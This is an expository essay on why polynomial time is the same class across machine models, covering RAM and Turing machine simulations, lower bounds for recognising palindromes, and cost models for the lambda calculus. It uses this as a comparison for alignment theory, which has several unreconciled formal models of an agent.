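# Why polynomial time is the same on different machines, and why alignment theory has no agreed model of an agent

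## Polynomial time, machine models and models of an agent

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Its theorems are about abstract computers, which mathematicians have defined in many ways, for example as a head moving along a tape, a program acting on numbered memory registers, or a set of rules for rewriting formulas. Each definition is called a machine model, and it fixes what counts as one step. The number of steps a task takes depends on the model, but most models can solve the same problems in polynomial time. Polynomial time means a running time of at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as n squared or n cubed for an input of length n. A researcher working with one of these models can therefore use results about polynomial time that were proved on another.

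Alignment theory is the mathematical study of what it would take for an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. Its theorems are about agents, but researchers use several definitions of an agent that nobody has shown to be equivalent, so it is often unclear whether a theorem about one kind of agent implies anything about another. Complexity theory is a useful comparison because it has a precise, proven answer to the same question about models of a machine.

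### Problems, steps and machines

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that can be asked about any of infinitely many inputs. One example is whether a given string of 0s and 1s is a palindrome, which means it reads the same in both directions. The string 0110 is a palindrome, but 0111 is not.

The length of the input, n, is the number of symbols in the string. If the input is a number, n is how many digits it has, not its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a number with 60 binary digits, which can exceed the age of the universe in seconds. Although such an input is short, finding its divisors by trying every smaller number in turn is impractical.

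Running time depends on the string as well as its length. A string that begins with 0 and ends with 1 fails at the first comparison, while a palindrome has to go through all of them. Complexity theorists normally count the worst case, the largest number of steps over all inputs of length n.

What counts as a step depends on the machine. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing defined in 1936, has a finite program and one or more tapes divided into cells. In one step it reads the symbol under each head, writes a symbol there, moves each head by at most one cell and enters a new internal state. To check whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome, a machine with one tape can record the leftmost symbol in its state, erase it, move to the right-hand end, compare and erase the symbol there, then move back and repeat. The passes take about n steps, then n − 1, then n − 2 and so on, which add up to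 roughly n²/2, or about 500,000 steps for 1,000 symbols. A machine with two tapes can copy the string to the second tape, rewind one head, and then move the heads in opposite directions, comparing symbols as it goes. This takes about 3n steps, or 3,000 for the same string.

A random-access machine (RAM) is closer to a real computer. *Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) defines one with a fixed program and an endless row of numbered registers, each of which can hold any whole number. The program can add, subtract, copy, read, print and jump to another line, and it can access any register directly by its number. To check whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome, it reads the string into n registers and compares the first with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. The time this takes depends on the cost model, which is the rule for how much time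 each operation counts as taking. At unit cost, every operation counts as one step, and the total is proportional to n. At logarithmic cost, the time for an operation depends on the length of the numbers involved. The register numbers run up to about n, so they have about log n digits, and the total becomes proportional to n log n.

Theorists compare such totals with big-O notation, which ignores constant factors and short inputs. A running time is O(n²) if there is a constant c such that the time is at most c times n² for all inputs above some fixed length. For example, n²/2 + 5n is O(n²) because it is at most n² when n is 10 or more. The class P contains every decision problem that some algorithm solves in time O(nᵏ) for some fixed k. The palindrome problem is in P on all three machines above, although the running time is quadratic on one and linear on another.

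### What the models of the 1930s left open

In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Turing and others each defined what it means to compute something, to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide every question of logic. These first machine models had nothing to do with speed. They look very different but can compute exactly the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, anything computable in Church's lambda calculus is computable by a Turing machine, and the same holds for any other pair. This equivalence is the main evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that these definitions capture everything a mechanical procedure can do.

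That equivalence puts no limit on time. A simulation, a procedure by which one machine reproduces the computation of another, is enough to show that two models compute the same functions, however slow it is. A simulation that turned t steps into 2^t steps would be acceptable in the theory of the 1930s, but it would turn a palindrome check of 1,000 steps into one that no physical computer could finish. A theory of efficient computation therefore needs a stronger equivalence between machines, one that limits the overhead (the extra time or space that a simulation needs).

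### Two arguments for polynomial time

Alan Cobham, a researcher at IBM, opened a 1964 talk in Jerusalem by asking whether it is harder to multiply than to add, and why (quoted in Urquhart 2000, *question for DMNNA panel*). He wanted an answer that didn't depend on a particular computer, so he had to ask what counts as a step. In his Turing Award lecture, *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, Cook (1983) concluded that this question has no single clear answer. The time needed to multiply two n-digit numbers, for example, depends on the machine. The fastest method Cook could cite for a Turing machine with several tapes took slightly more than n log n steps, but Arnold Schönhage had proposed a machine that builds its storage structure as it runs and can multiply in time proportional to n. Just reading the numbers takes that long, so on Schönhage's machine multiplying is no harder than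 adding, up to a constant factor. Cook commented that either multiplication is easier than people had thought or the machine cheats.

Cobham avoided the difficulty by asking a coarser question: which functions can a machine compute in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input? He gave two reasons for thinking this class natural. It is the same on all the usual machines, and it is closed under composition, meaning that if two functions belong to it, so does the function that applies one and then the other. Suppose one program strips the punctuation from a text of length n in n² steps, and another takes m² steps to check whether a string of length m is a palindrome. A Turing machine writes at most one symbol per step on its output tape, so the stripped text has at most n² symbols, and the check takes at most n⁴ steps. The total is still polynomial. Programmers build large programs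 out of small ones, so a notion of efficiency that wasn't closed under composition would be awkward to use.

Cobham also defined the class without mentioning machines. His definition starts from a few simple functions and adds whatever can be built from them by composition and a restricted form of recursion. The recursion works through a number digit by digit, and its values must stay below a bound set by a function already built. Bellantoni and Cook later defined the same class without an explicit bound, by restricting which inputs a recursion may run on. The agreement between these definitions and the machine-based ones counts in favour of the class.

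The mathematician Jack Edmonds came to polynomial time from a practical problem in his 1965 paper *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*. He had an algorithm for maximum matching: given a network of points and connecting lines, pick as many lines as possible so that no two share a point. Trying every combination works, but the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. Edmonds's method took at most on the order of n⁴ steps for n points. To claim this as a mathematical result, he needed a notion of a "good" algorithm, one whose difficulty grows "only algebraically" with the size of the problem. He did not set up a formal machine. He thought it plausible that every algorithm could be broken into elementary steps of comparable effort, and he appealed to something like Church's thesis to make up for the lack of a formal machine. That appeal needed the support of Cobham's point about machines.

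Edmonds warned that it would be unfortunate if any rigid criterion, including his own, held up the development of useful algorithms. The worry is reasonable, because a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ is polynomial but useless, while 2 to the power 0.000001n is exponential but practical for any input of ordinary size. Cook observed that natural problems do not seem to have best algorithms with such running times. One awkward case was the simplex method for linear programming, which works well in practice but takes exponential time on its worst inputs. However, Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that a different algorithm solves linear programming in polynomial time, so the problem is in P.

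### Why the class has to be polynomial

The choice of polynomials, as opposed to some other family of running times, follows from a fact that Cook gives in his lecture. In general, each of the competing machine models can simulate any other while at most squaring the running time. (Some pairs of models need a cube; the argument below works in the same way.)

A theorist who wants a class of running times that picks out the same problems on every model should include linear time, since reading the input takes n steps. If the class contains a running time t, it should also contain t², because a problem that takes time t on one machine may take t² on another. Squaring n repeatedly gives n², n⁴, n⁸ and, after k squarings, n to the power 2ᵏ. Every fixed power of n is below some member of this list. For example, n¹⁰⁰ is below n¹²⁸, which takes seven squarings. So the class must cover every problem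 solvable in polynomial time.

A polynomial running time stays polynomial after any fixed number of squarings. If the running time is at most nᶜ, squaring it once gives at most n²ᶜ, and squaring it k times gives at most n to the power c·2ᵏ. This exponent is constant because c and k don't depend on the input. For example, a chain of ten simulations that each square the running time would turn n into n¹⁰²⁴, which is impractical but still polynomial. This can fail if the number of squarings grows with the input. If it grew as the base-2 logarithm of n, a running time of n would become nⁿ, which outgrows every polynomial.

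Polynomial time is thus the smallest class that contains linear time and is closed under squaring. EXP, the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in n, is also closed under squaring, since squaring only doubles the exponent. But exponential time fails Cobham's other requirement, composition. A program that runs for 2ⁿ steps can write an output of length 2ⁿ, and a second such program would take 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps to process it. Some classes larger than EXP meet both requirements, so invariance and composition single out P only if we also ask for the smallest class. Edmonds's argument gives a reason to ask for it, because the aim was to capture efficiency.

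Cook puts the overhead between the leading random-access models at no more than a logarithmic factor. If those were the only machines, a much smaller class than polynomial time would be the same on all of them, consisting of running times of the form n times a fixed power of log n. Including Turing machines requires enlarging the class to the polynomials, and palindromes show that their greater overhead is not just a result of weak proofs. In 1966 Cobham proved a lower bound for a Turing machine with one head on a read-only input tape. Cook reports that it applies to recognizing palindromes, where the running time multiplied by the working memory must grow at least as fast as n². With two heads on the input, 2n steps and a constant amount of memory are enough.

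### The invariance thesis

The general claim is the invariance thesis, which goes back to *On Tape Versus Core* (Slot and van Emde Boas, 1984). Its strong form says that all reasonable machine models can simulate each other with polynomial overhead in time and constant-factor overhead in space (the amount of memory used). The weak form, also known as the extended Church–Turing thesis, keeps only the condition on time, which is enough to make P the same on all reasonable machines.

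Theorists who study very small amounts of memory need the strong form, with its stricter condition on space. For example, a program can check whether a string of length n is a palindrome while storing only two positions in the string, which takes about log n digits of working memory. Multiplying this by a constant keeps it on the scale of log n, but squaring it gives (log n)², which defines a strictly larger class of problems.

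*(Leftmost-Outermost) Beta Reduction Is Invariant, Indeed* (Accattoli and Dal Lago, 2016) treats the thesis as a stipulation of when a model may count as "reasonable". On that reading, no machine can refute the thesis, because a machine that fails the condition doesn't count as reasonable. The substantive results are the many individual simulation theorems. *Turing Machines for Dummies* (Van Emde Boas, 2012) covers Turing machines with several tapes, several heads on one tape, or tapes of more than one dimension, all of which meet the strong form of the thesis. Some other models do not fit so well, and quantum computers are the best-known doubtful case.

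Invariance also has limits. Forster, Kunze and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mechanised Proof of the Time Invariance Thesis* that any Turing-complete model will do for studying computability, but that models are interchangeable for studying efficiency only if polynomial differences do not matter. For example, whether recognising palindromes takes linear or quadratic time depends on the machine, but the problem is in P either way.

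### Agents, and a test for their models

In alignment theory, an agent is something that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever its actions affect and its observations come from. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to its next action. Many theorists add a reward, a number the agent tries to make large over time, and a prior, the probabilities the agent gives to possible worlds before seeing any evidence.

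Suppose an environment presents an agent with one string after another and awards a point each time the agent correctly says whether the string is a palindrome. If the agent knows this rule, its best policy is to check each string and answer truthfully. If it doesn't, it has to learn from the points it receives, and its early answers depend on its prior. An agent that starts out nearly certain that "yes" always earns a point will keep answering "yes" for some time. The correct answer for each string is the same on every machine model, but what the agent should do also depends on assumptions about what it believes and how it chooses.

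An agent framework is a formal account of those assumptions, and the frameworks in use differ in more than speed. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, a prior over all computable environments and a rule for choosing actions. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and takes no actions. A trained neural network can have a policy that anyone with a copy can run, but the network's definition does not determine what it believes or wants, or whether those words apply to it.

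The test for both machine models and agent frameworks is whether a result proved in one holds in the others, and with what loss. With P, a simulation translates one machine's program into another's, the yes-or-no answers stay the same, and the loss is at most a polynomial factor in time. For agents, the translation, what it preserves and the loss must each be worked out anew. The result must be one that can be stated in both frameworks, so a theorem about actions can't carry over to a model without actions. Someone must then specify which agent in the second framework corresponds to a given agent in the first. The loss may be in reward, mistakes or computing time. Suppose a theorem guarantees that an agent gives at most ten wrong answers about palindromes. If it carries over with the number of mistakes squared, the new limit is a hundred, which may still be useful. If it carries over only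 up to a constant that nobody can bound, it guarantees that the mistakes will end but gives no idea when.

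## Turing machines and random-access machines

Theorists usually prove general theorems about Turing machines but design algorithms for something closer to a random-access machine (RAM). Much of complexity theory therefore depends on being able to translate between the two, and Cook and Reckhow worked out how much the running time can increase in each direction. They objected that general theorems referred to Turing machines with several tapes, which look nothing like the computers that carry out real calculations, and that analyses of algorithms for "real" computers often left out which arithmetic operations the computer had and how long its numbers could get. Their definition of a RAM specifies both the operations and the length of the numbers.

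### The instructions and their cost

The RAM has eight kinds of instruction. The time each one takes depends on a function l(n), which is roughly the time needed to store the number n.

| Instruction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Put a fixed number in a register | 1 |
| Add two registers, or subtract one from the other, and store the result | l(first number) + l(second number) |
| Copy from the register whose address is in another register | l(address) + l(number copied) |
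| Copy into the register whose address is in another register | l(address) + l(number copied) |
| Jump to a given line if a register holds a positive number | l(number in the register) |
| Read the next input number, or print a register | l(number read or printed) |

The model includes the two copying instructions because a program with a fixed number of lines can name only a fixed number of registers, while inputs can have any length. To check whether an input is a palindrome, for example, the program tracks two positions, increasing one from the left end and decreasing the other from the right end, and copies out the symbols at those positions.

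At unit cost, l(n) is always 1. At logarithmic cost, l(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up, with a minimum of 1. This is about the number of binary digits in n, so adding 1,000 to 1,000,000 has a logarithmic cost of 10 + 20 = 30. Cook and Reckhow proposed the logarithmic version because a register of their RAM can hold a number of any size, but a physical computer must spread a long number over several memory words.

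The choice between unit and logarithmic cost matters for a program that keeps adding a register to itself. Each addition doubles the number, so a million additions produce a number with about a million binary digits. Under unit cost, this takes only a million units of time. Under logarithmic cost, doubling a k-digit number takes about 2k units, so a million units allow only about 1,000 doublings. Cook and Reckhow left out multiplication, which their RAM can build quickly from additions. A RAM that multiplies in a single step is a different case, because squaring a number doubles its number of digits.

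### Running a RAM program on a Turing machine

A Turing machine has no addressable registers, so it has to store the RAM's memory as a list. In Cook and Reckhow's simulation, one work tape holds an entry for every register the program has written to so far, in order of address. Each entry has `*` followed by the address in binary, then `#` followed by the contents in binary. If register 1 holds 6, register 2 holds 1 and register 5 holds 2, the tape reads `*1#110*10#1*101#10`.

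Suppose the next instruction is to copy into register 3 from the register whose address is in register 5. The Turing machine runs along the tape until it finds the address 101, and copies the contents, 10, to a spare tape. It then finds the address 10 in the same way and copies the contents, 1. Finally, it inserts the entry `*11#1` between those for registers 2 and 5, moving the later entries along to make room. Other instructions work in much the same way. For an addition, the machine fetches both numbers, adds them digit by digit on the spare tapes and writes the sum into the list. Every instruction takes a small, fixed number of passes along the work tape, so the time it takes depends on how long the tape can get.

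Cook and Reckhow proved in a lemma that if a RAM's computation has total logarithmic cost T, the work tape of the Turing machine simulating it uses at most a constant times T cells. Each RAM instruction changes at most one register, and the number of digits in the address and contents it writes is at most a constant times the instruction's cost. Since the costs add up to T, the total number of digits written is at most a constant times T.

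The tape can be much longer under the unit-cost measure. The sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one, so the longest number in memory gains at most one digit per instruction and has at most about T digits after T instructions. The program can write to at most T registers, so the tape may need on the order of T² cells.

The RAM executes at most T instructions, and the Turing machine makes a few passes along the tape for each one, so the total number of steps is on the order of T × T = T² at logarithmic cost and T × T² = T³ at unit cost. Cook and Reckhow could drop the constant factors because a Turing machine can always be made faster by a constant factor. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) had shown how to do this in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, by using a larger alphabet to pack several symbols into each cell and doing several of the old steps in one.

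A RAM algorithm with running time T = n² on an input of length n has T equal to a million when n is 1,000. If T is measured by logarithmic cost, the Turing machine needs at most T² = n⁴ steps, or 10¹². If T is measured by unit cost, it needs at most T³ = n⁶ steps, or 10¹⁸. At a billion steps per second, 10¹² steps would take about 17 minutes and 10¹⁸ steps about 32 years.

These are upper limits, and most programs take far fewer steps. Suppose a program compares each of 1,000 numbers with every other, all the numbers are below 1,000, and each comparison counts as one instruction. The program executes a million instructions but uses only about 1,000 registers. Each entry on the work tape needs at most 10 digits for the address, 10 for the contents and two markers, so the entries fill about 22,000 cells. With five passes per instruction, the Turing machine takes about 10¹¹ steps, or under two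 minutes at the same speed. The cost model affects only the guarantee, not what the Turing machine does. The unit-cost guarantee for this program is 10¹⁸ steps. At logarithmic cost, each instruction handles two numbers of at most 10 digits and costs at most 20, so T is 20 million and the guarantee is 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

Some programs make the simulation take cubic time. A program could spend half of its million instructions (not counting those that run the loop) doubling a number and the other half copying the result into new registers. It would end with half a million registers holding half a million digits each, and the Turing machine would scan a tape of up to 250 billion cells for every instruction.

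### Running a Turing machine on a RAM

The reverse simulation is simpler and slows the computation much less. The RAM stores each tape in two arrays, one for the cells to the left of the starting point and one for those to the right, with one symbol per register. All the arrays share a single row of registers, so the program interleaves them. A two-tape machine needs four arrays. The first can occupy registers 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second registers 2, 7, 12 and so on, and the other two follow the same pattern, which leaves registers 0, 5, 10 and so on for the program's own variables.

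For each step of the Turing machine, the RAM looks up the symbols under the heads, applies the matching rule, writes the new symbols and changes each head position by at most one. The rules are part of the RAM's program, so applying them takes a fixed time. Only the time to reach the registers grows. In T steps a head moves at most T cells from its start, so an address is at most a constant times T, and reaching it takes time on the order of l(T). The total is on the order of T × l(T). For a million steps, the total is about 20 million at logarithmic cost and about a million at unit cost, each times a constant.

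Even the logarithmic factor is mostly avoidable. Katajainen, van Leeuwen and Penttonen (1988), in *Fast simulation of Turing machines by random access machines*, reduced the logarithmic cost to the order of T + (n + U) log log S, where n is the length of the input, U the length of the output and S the number of cells used. For a yes-or-no problem with n = 1,000 and S = 1,000,000, the second term is only about 4,000.

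The two directions together show that P is the same class on both machines. A problem that a Turing machine solves in nᶜ steps takes a RAM at most about nᶜ log n time, which is below nᶜ⁺¹ for long inputs. A problem that a RAM solves in nᶜ time takes a Turing machine at most n²ᶜ or n³ᶜ steps, depending on the cost model. *Program algebra for random access machine programs* (2020) gives the same argument for RAM programs written in a formal notation.

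Algorithm designers now mostly use a variant called the word RAM, in which a register holds only a limited number of digits and each operation on it counts as one step. The limit prevents the repeated doubling that makes unit-cost machines slow to simulate. If every address and number has at most about log n digits, the work tape has on the order of T log n cells, and the simulation takes on the order of T² log n steps instead of T³. *Beyond Bits* (2026), an introduction to models of computation, calls simulating a word RAM on a Turing machine tedious, but adds that the choice between the two doesn't affect which problems are solvable in polynomial time.

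Real computers also keep their program in the same memory as their data, which Cook and Reckhow's RAM does not. They compared it with a stored-program machine that has no instruction for using one register's contents as an address. A program on that machine computes the address and writes it into one of its own instructions just before executing that instruction. Even with this self-modification, the two machines' running times differ by at most a constant factor. Six stored-program instructions are enough to replace any one RAM instruction. In the other direction, the RAM keeps the stored program in an array and interprets it line by line, in time proportional to the program's original running time.

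### From many tapes to one

The Turing machine in Cook and Reckhow's simulation has several tapes, while Turing's original machine had one. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that simulating several tapes on one at most squares the running time. Their one-tape machine interleaves the tapes in blocks. One block holds the symbols currently under all the heads, the next block holds the symbols one cell to the right on every tape, and so on in both directions. After each simulated step, the machine sweeps across everything written so far and shifts the symbols of any tape that has moved. The written part grows by at most a fixed number of cells per step, so after T steps it has on the order of T cells, and T sweeps take on the order of T² steps.

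No simulation can do better in general. Frederick Hennie proved in 1965 that some tasks take quadratically longer on one tape, and *Old Ideas and Lower Bounds on SAT* (2010) credits him with the first quadratic lower bound for palindromes on a single-tape machine. The symbols that need comparing can lie far apart on the tape, and on each trip between them the head can carry only the small amount of information held in the machine's internal state. *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008), a page of course notes, turns this into a short proof.

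Consider the palindromes of length 4n that consist of a block of n letters, each a or b, then 2n copies of a filler letter c, then the first block in reverse. There are 2ⁿ of them. The crossing sequence at a boundary between two cells is the list of states the machine is in each time its head crosses that boundary. It contains all the information that the machine carries from one side of the boundary to the other.

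If two different strings x and y from this set had the same crossing sequence at boundaries in their filler, we could join the part of x to the left of its boundary to the part of y to the right of its boundary. The machine would behave on the left part as it did on x and on the right part as it did on y, because the states at the crossings match, so it would accept the joined string. But that string starts with the block from x and ends with the reversed block from y, so it is not a palindrome. Therefore, on a machine that always answers correctly, no two of the 2ⁿ strings can share a crossing sequence in their filler.

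If the machine takes at most T steps, the head crosses at least one of the 2n boundaries in the filler at most ℓ = T/(2n) times. A machine with q states has at most q to the power ℓ + 1 crossing sequences of length ℓ or less. It needs at least 2ⁿ of them, so ℓ must be at least n/log₂ q − 1, and T must be at least 2n(n/log₂ q − 1). For a machine with 16 states and a string of 1,000 symbols, n is 250 and the minimum is 30,750 steps, compared with about 3,000 for the two-tape method. For 100,000 symbols, the minimum is about 312 million, compared with 300,000. A machine with more states can carry more information on each trip, which lowers the constant, but the number of states does not depend on the input, so the time still grows as n².

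Katz (2007), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, describes such arguments as rare examples of direct lower bounds in complexity theory. In the palindrome result, the input occupies the only tape the machine can write on. *Combinatorial lower bound arguments for deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines* proves a quadratic lower bound for simulating two tapes with one even when the input is on a separate tape that the machine reads from left to right.

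A machine with two tapes avoids nearly all of this loss. Hennie and Stearns (1966), in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, showed how it can simulate T steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in on the order of T log T steps. One tape stores all the simulated tapes as parallel tracks, and the symbols under the simulated heads always sit in one "home" column. When a simulated head moves, the machine shifts the contents of that track past the home column. Shifting the whole track each time would take quadratic time again, so Hennie and Stearns left empty space in the track. They divided it on each side of the home column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, each with two levels, so that an area can be empty, half full or full.

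Most shifts involve only the small areas near the home column. When those run empty or overflow, the machine uses its second tape to redistribute symbols between them and the next larger area. A redistribution that reaches the i-th area takes on the order of 2ⁱ steps, but it happens at most about once every 2ⁱ⁻² simulated steps, so redistributions of each size take at most a constant times T steps in total. There are about log T sizes, so the whole simulation takes on the order of T log T steps. For a million simulated steps, this is about 20 million, times a constant, compared with 10¹² for the one-tape method.

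The shape of the tape also affects running time. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a machine with ordinary tapes can simulate T steps of a machine whose head moves over a plane of squares in T² steps, by recording the head's whole history and searching it for the last visit to the current square. Pippenger and Fischer (1979) reduced this to the order of T^1.5 in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*. Hennie had already found a computation for which no simulation can do better if the simulation reads its input and writes its output in the same order as the original. Biedl, Demaine and Vinař (2003) proved in *Palindrome Recognition Using a Multidimensional Tape* that recognizing palindromes of length n on a single tape with two or more dimensions takes time on the order of n²/log n.

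### Cook's verdict on what a step is

These results compare definitions of a step but don't show which one is right. Cook reviewed the candidates in 1983 and was not fully satisfied even with his own. He wrote that measuring an operation's time according to the length of the numbers involved works, but is not completely convincing. He thought the most satisfying model mathematically was probably Schönhage's storage modification machine, which builds its storage structure as it runs. Cook described it as equivalent to a unit-cost RAM that can only copy, add or subtract one, and store or retrieve a number. Schönhage's machine slightly generalises one that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky proposed in 1958, and Cook considered it the most general machine that could be said to do a bounded amount of work in one step.

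Cook's doubt came from multiplication. As a graduate student he had tried to prove that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps on a Turing machine, until Andrei Toom published a much faster method. Cook and Stål Aanderaa then proved a weaker lower bound, n log n divided by (log log n)², for machines that must print each digit of the product before reading further digits of the factors. Schönhage's machine needs only linear time, so Cook suspected that it cheats. *Integer Multiplication in Time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) has since slightly improved the best Turing machine method, removing the last extra factor from the one Cook cited and confirming a conjecture from 1971. For numbers of a million binary digits, n log n is about 20 million, compared with a million for linear time, ignoring constants.

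Cook's version of the RAM ignores the length of numbers when counting steps, but this can understate the running time only slightly. A step can raise the largest number in memory by at most one, so after T steps no number has more than about log T digits. Counting those digits would raise the running time from T to at most about T log T. By Cook and Reckhow's theorem, a Turing machine could then do the same work in on the order of (T log T)² steps, which is polynomial whenever T is. So Cook's conclusion that "what is a step" has no single clear answer doesn't affect which problems are in P.

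### Results that depend on the machine

A theorem that a problem is in P holds on all these machines, but a theorem that it takes n² steps holds only for the machine named in it. Cook and Reckhow proved that a RAM with a time limit U can solve some problem that no RAM can solve within a limit T, provided that T/U falls towards zero as inputs get longer. For Turing machines, Hennie and Stearns needed (T log T)/U to fall towards zero, because they had to simulate machines with any number of tapes on a machine with a fixed number. Increasing the limit from n² to n² log log n therefore lets a RAM solve more problems, but Hennie and Stearns's theorem does not settle whether the same is true of Turing machines. Both theorems cover an increase from n² to n³, or from any fixed power to the next, so for any fixed power of n, P contains problems that take longer on either machine.

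Lower bounds weaken when they are transferred from Turing machines to RAMs. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, studied whether a system with finitely many states and a stack can get from one given state to another, a basic problem in the analysis of recursive programs. The standard algorithms take cubic time. Majumdar proved that no Turing machine, with any number of tapes, can solve the problem in time proportional to N^(2 − ε) for any ε > 0, where N is the input size. Very few bounds of this kind exist for problems in P. To transfer Majumdar's bound to RAMs, suppose that a RAM solves the problem at a logarithmic cost of T. A Turing machine can then solve it in T² steps, so T² must be at least about N², and T at least about N. But a RAM already needs about N time to read the input, so the transferred bound adds nothing.

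A recent theorem about memory also gives no saving for RAMs when it is applied through Cook and Reckhow's simulation. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that if a Turing machine with several tapes can compute something in t steps, some Turing machine can compute it using only on the order of √(t log t) cells. For a million steps that is about 4,500 cells, ignoring the constant. The simulation turns a RAM computation with a logarithmic cost of a million into 10¹² Turing machine steps, for which Williams's theorem allows about 6 million cells. That is more than the million or so cells that the RAM's memory already takes up on the work tape. Williams wrote that he did not know how to extend the theorem to random-access machines in general, and could do so only for those whose sequence of memory accesses is easy to work out from the step number alone.

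Researchers who need an exact exponent therefore check each translation by hand. Majumdar's bound also applies to several other problems in program analysis, because earlier papers had shown, using the word RAM, that each is as hard as pushdown reachability, up to a factor of a fixed power of log n. Majumdar notes in a footnote that the translations between the problems run just as fast on a Turing machine with several tapes. Cook and Reckhow's theorem would not have guaranteed this, because it allows the running time to be squared.

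## The lambda calculus, where the cost of a step was long disputed

Church's lambda calculus has no tape and no registers. Its programs are formulas, or terms, and a computation rewrites a term until there is nothing left to rewrite. A term is either a variable such as x, a function λx. t, which takes an argument x and returns the term t, or an application t u, which applies t to u. There is one rule, beta reduction: replace (λx. t) u with t, putting a copy of u wherever x stood. Here is a computation with two beta steps:

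```
(λx. x x)(λz. z)  →  (λz. z)(λz. z)
                  →  λz. z
```

The function λx. x x applies its argument to itself, and λz. z returns its argument unchanged. Applying the first to the second gives λz. z, which is a normal form, meaning that no beta step applies to it. Data are also functions. "True" is λx. λy. x, which returns the first of two arguments, and "false" is λx. λy. y, which returns the second. A program that recognizes palindromes is a term that reduces to one of these two when applied to an encoded string.

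The obvious measure of time is the number of beta steps, but this depends on the order in which we take them. Let Ω be (λx. x x)(λx. x x), which reduces to itself forever. The term (λx. y) Ω reaches y in one step if we apply the outer function first, because that function discards its argument, but we never finish if we keep reducing Ω instead. A rule for choosing the next step is called a strategy. The classic strategy, leftmost-outermost reduction, takes outer steps before inner ones and left before right, and it finds the normal form whenever one exists.

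### Size explosion

Even with a fixed strategy, counting beta steps looks unsafe, because a single step can copy an argument of any size. Accattoli and Dal Lago demonstrate the problem with a family of terms that double their argument repeatedly. Let t₁ be λy. y y, and let tₙ₊₁ be λy. tₙ (y y). Each function doubles its argument and passes the result on to the next, so t₂ x reduces as follows:

```
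t₂ x  →  t₁ (x x)  →  (x x)(x x)
```

If we count one symbol for each variable, function and application, tₙ x has 5n + 1 symbols. After n beta steps it becomes a complete binary tree with 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 symbols.

| n | Symbols at the start | Beta steps | Symbols at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 21 | 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 26 | 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 51 | 10 | 2,047 |
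| 20 | 101 | 20 | 2,097,151 |
| 30 | 151 | 30 | 2,147,483,647 |

A Turing machine writes at most a fixed number of symbols per step, so it cannot print these results in time polynomial in n. Changing the strategy doesn't help, since every strategy has families of terms that grow this fast.

One solution is to take the size of terms into account, much as logarithmic cost does with numbers for the RAM. *Reasonable Space for the λ-Calculus, Logarithmically* (Accattoli, Dal Lago and Vanoni, 2022) discusses "ink time", the time needed to print every term in the computation. Ink time is polynomially related to Turing machine time, which is easy to prove. But it is hard to reason about because it depends on the size of every intermediate term, whereas programmers estimate a functional program's running time roughly by counting function calls.

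In 1978 Jean-Jacques Lévy defined an optimal form of reduction that shares work between copies, so that one parallel step does what would otherwise take many. Andrea Asperti and Harry Mairson proved in 1998 that some terms need only a polynomial number of these steps, although the work involved exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. According to *Strong Call-by-Value is Reasonable, Implosively* (Accattoli, Condoluci and Sacerdoti Coen, 2021), this result led researchers to believe that no strategy for computing full normal forms would have a reasonable step count.

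### Counting steps without making the copies

Results were more encouraging for weak evaluation, which never reduces inside the body of a function that is still waiting for its argument. Languages such as OCaml run programs this way. Guy Blelloch and John Greiner stated in 1995 that the number of beta steps is a reasonable measure of time for weak call-by-value evaluation, in which a function receives its argument only after the argument has been evaluated. Full normal forms require strong evaluation, which also reduces inside function bodies. Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, use strong evaluation to test whether two terms are equal.

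Accattoli and Dal Lago (2014), in *Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed*, proved that the number of leftmost-outermost steps is a reasonable cost for strong evaluation too, and they published an extended version in 2016. Their simulation delays substitutions. In place of copying u into every x, it attaches a note [x←u], meaning that x stands for u, and replaces occurrences of x later, one at a time. After n beta steps the exploding term looks like this:

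```
(y₁ y₁)[y₁←y₂ y₂][y₂←y₃ y₃] … [yₙ←x]
```

For n = 30, thirty short notes represent more than two billion symbols.

Sharing of this kind was already enough for weak evaluation, which can stop at such a compact result. A strong strategy would normally carry on replacing y₁, y₂ and so on until no notes applied, which would write out the whole tree in exponentially many small steps. So Accattoli and Dal Lago needed a rule for when to leave a note alone. They call a replacement useful in two cases:

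- The inserted term contains a possible beta step, taking into account the other notes that apply to it.
- The inserted term is a function, again taking the notes into account, and it lands where an argument is waiting for it.

The simulation skips any other replacement, because it would only make the result longer. None of the replacements in the exploding term is useful, so the simulation stops at the line above.

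A replacement that is useless in one term can be useful in another. In (λx. tₙ x)(λz. z), every x at the bottom of the tree becomes the identity function, which creates possible beta steps throughout the tree. The simulation then has to unfold the tree, which takes exponential time. But leftmost-outermost reduction takes 2ⁿ + n beta steps on this term, so the simulation's time is still polynomial in the number of beta steps.

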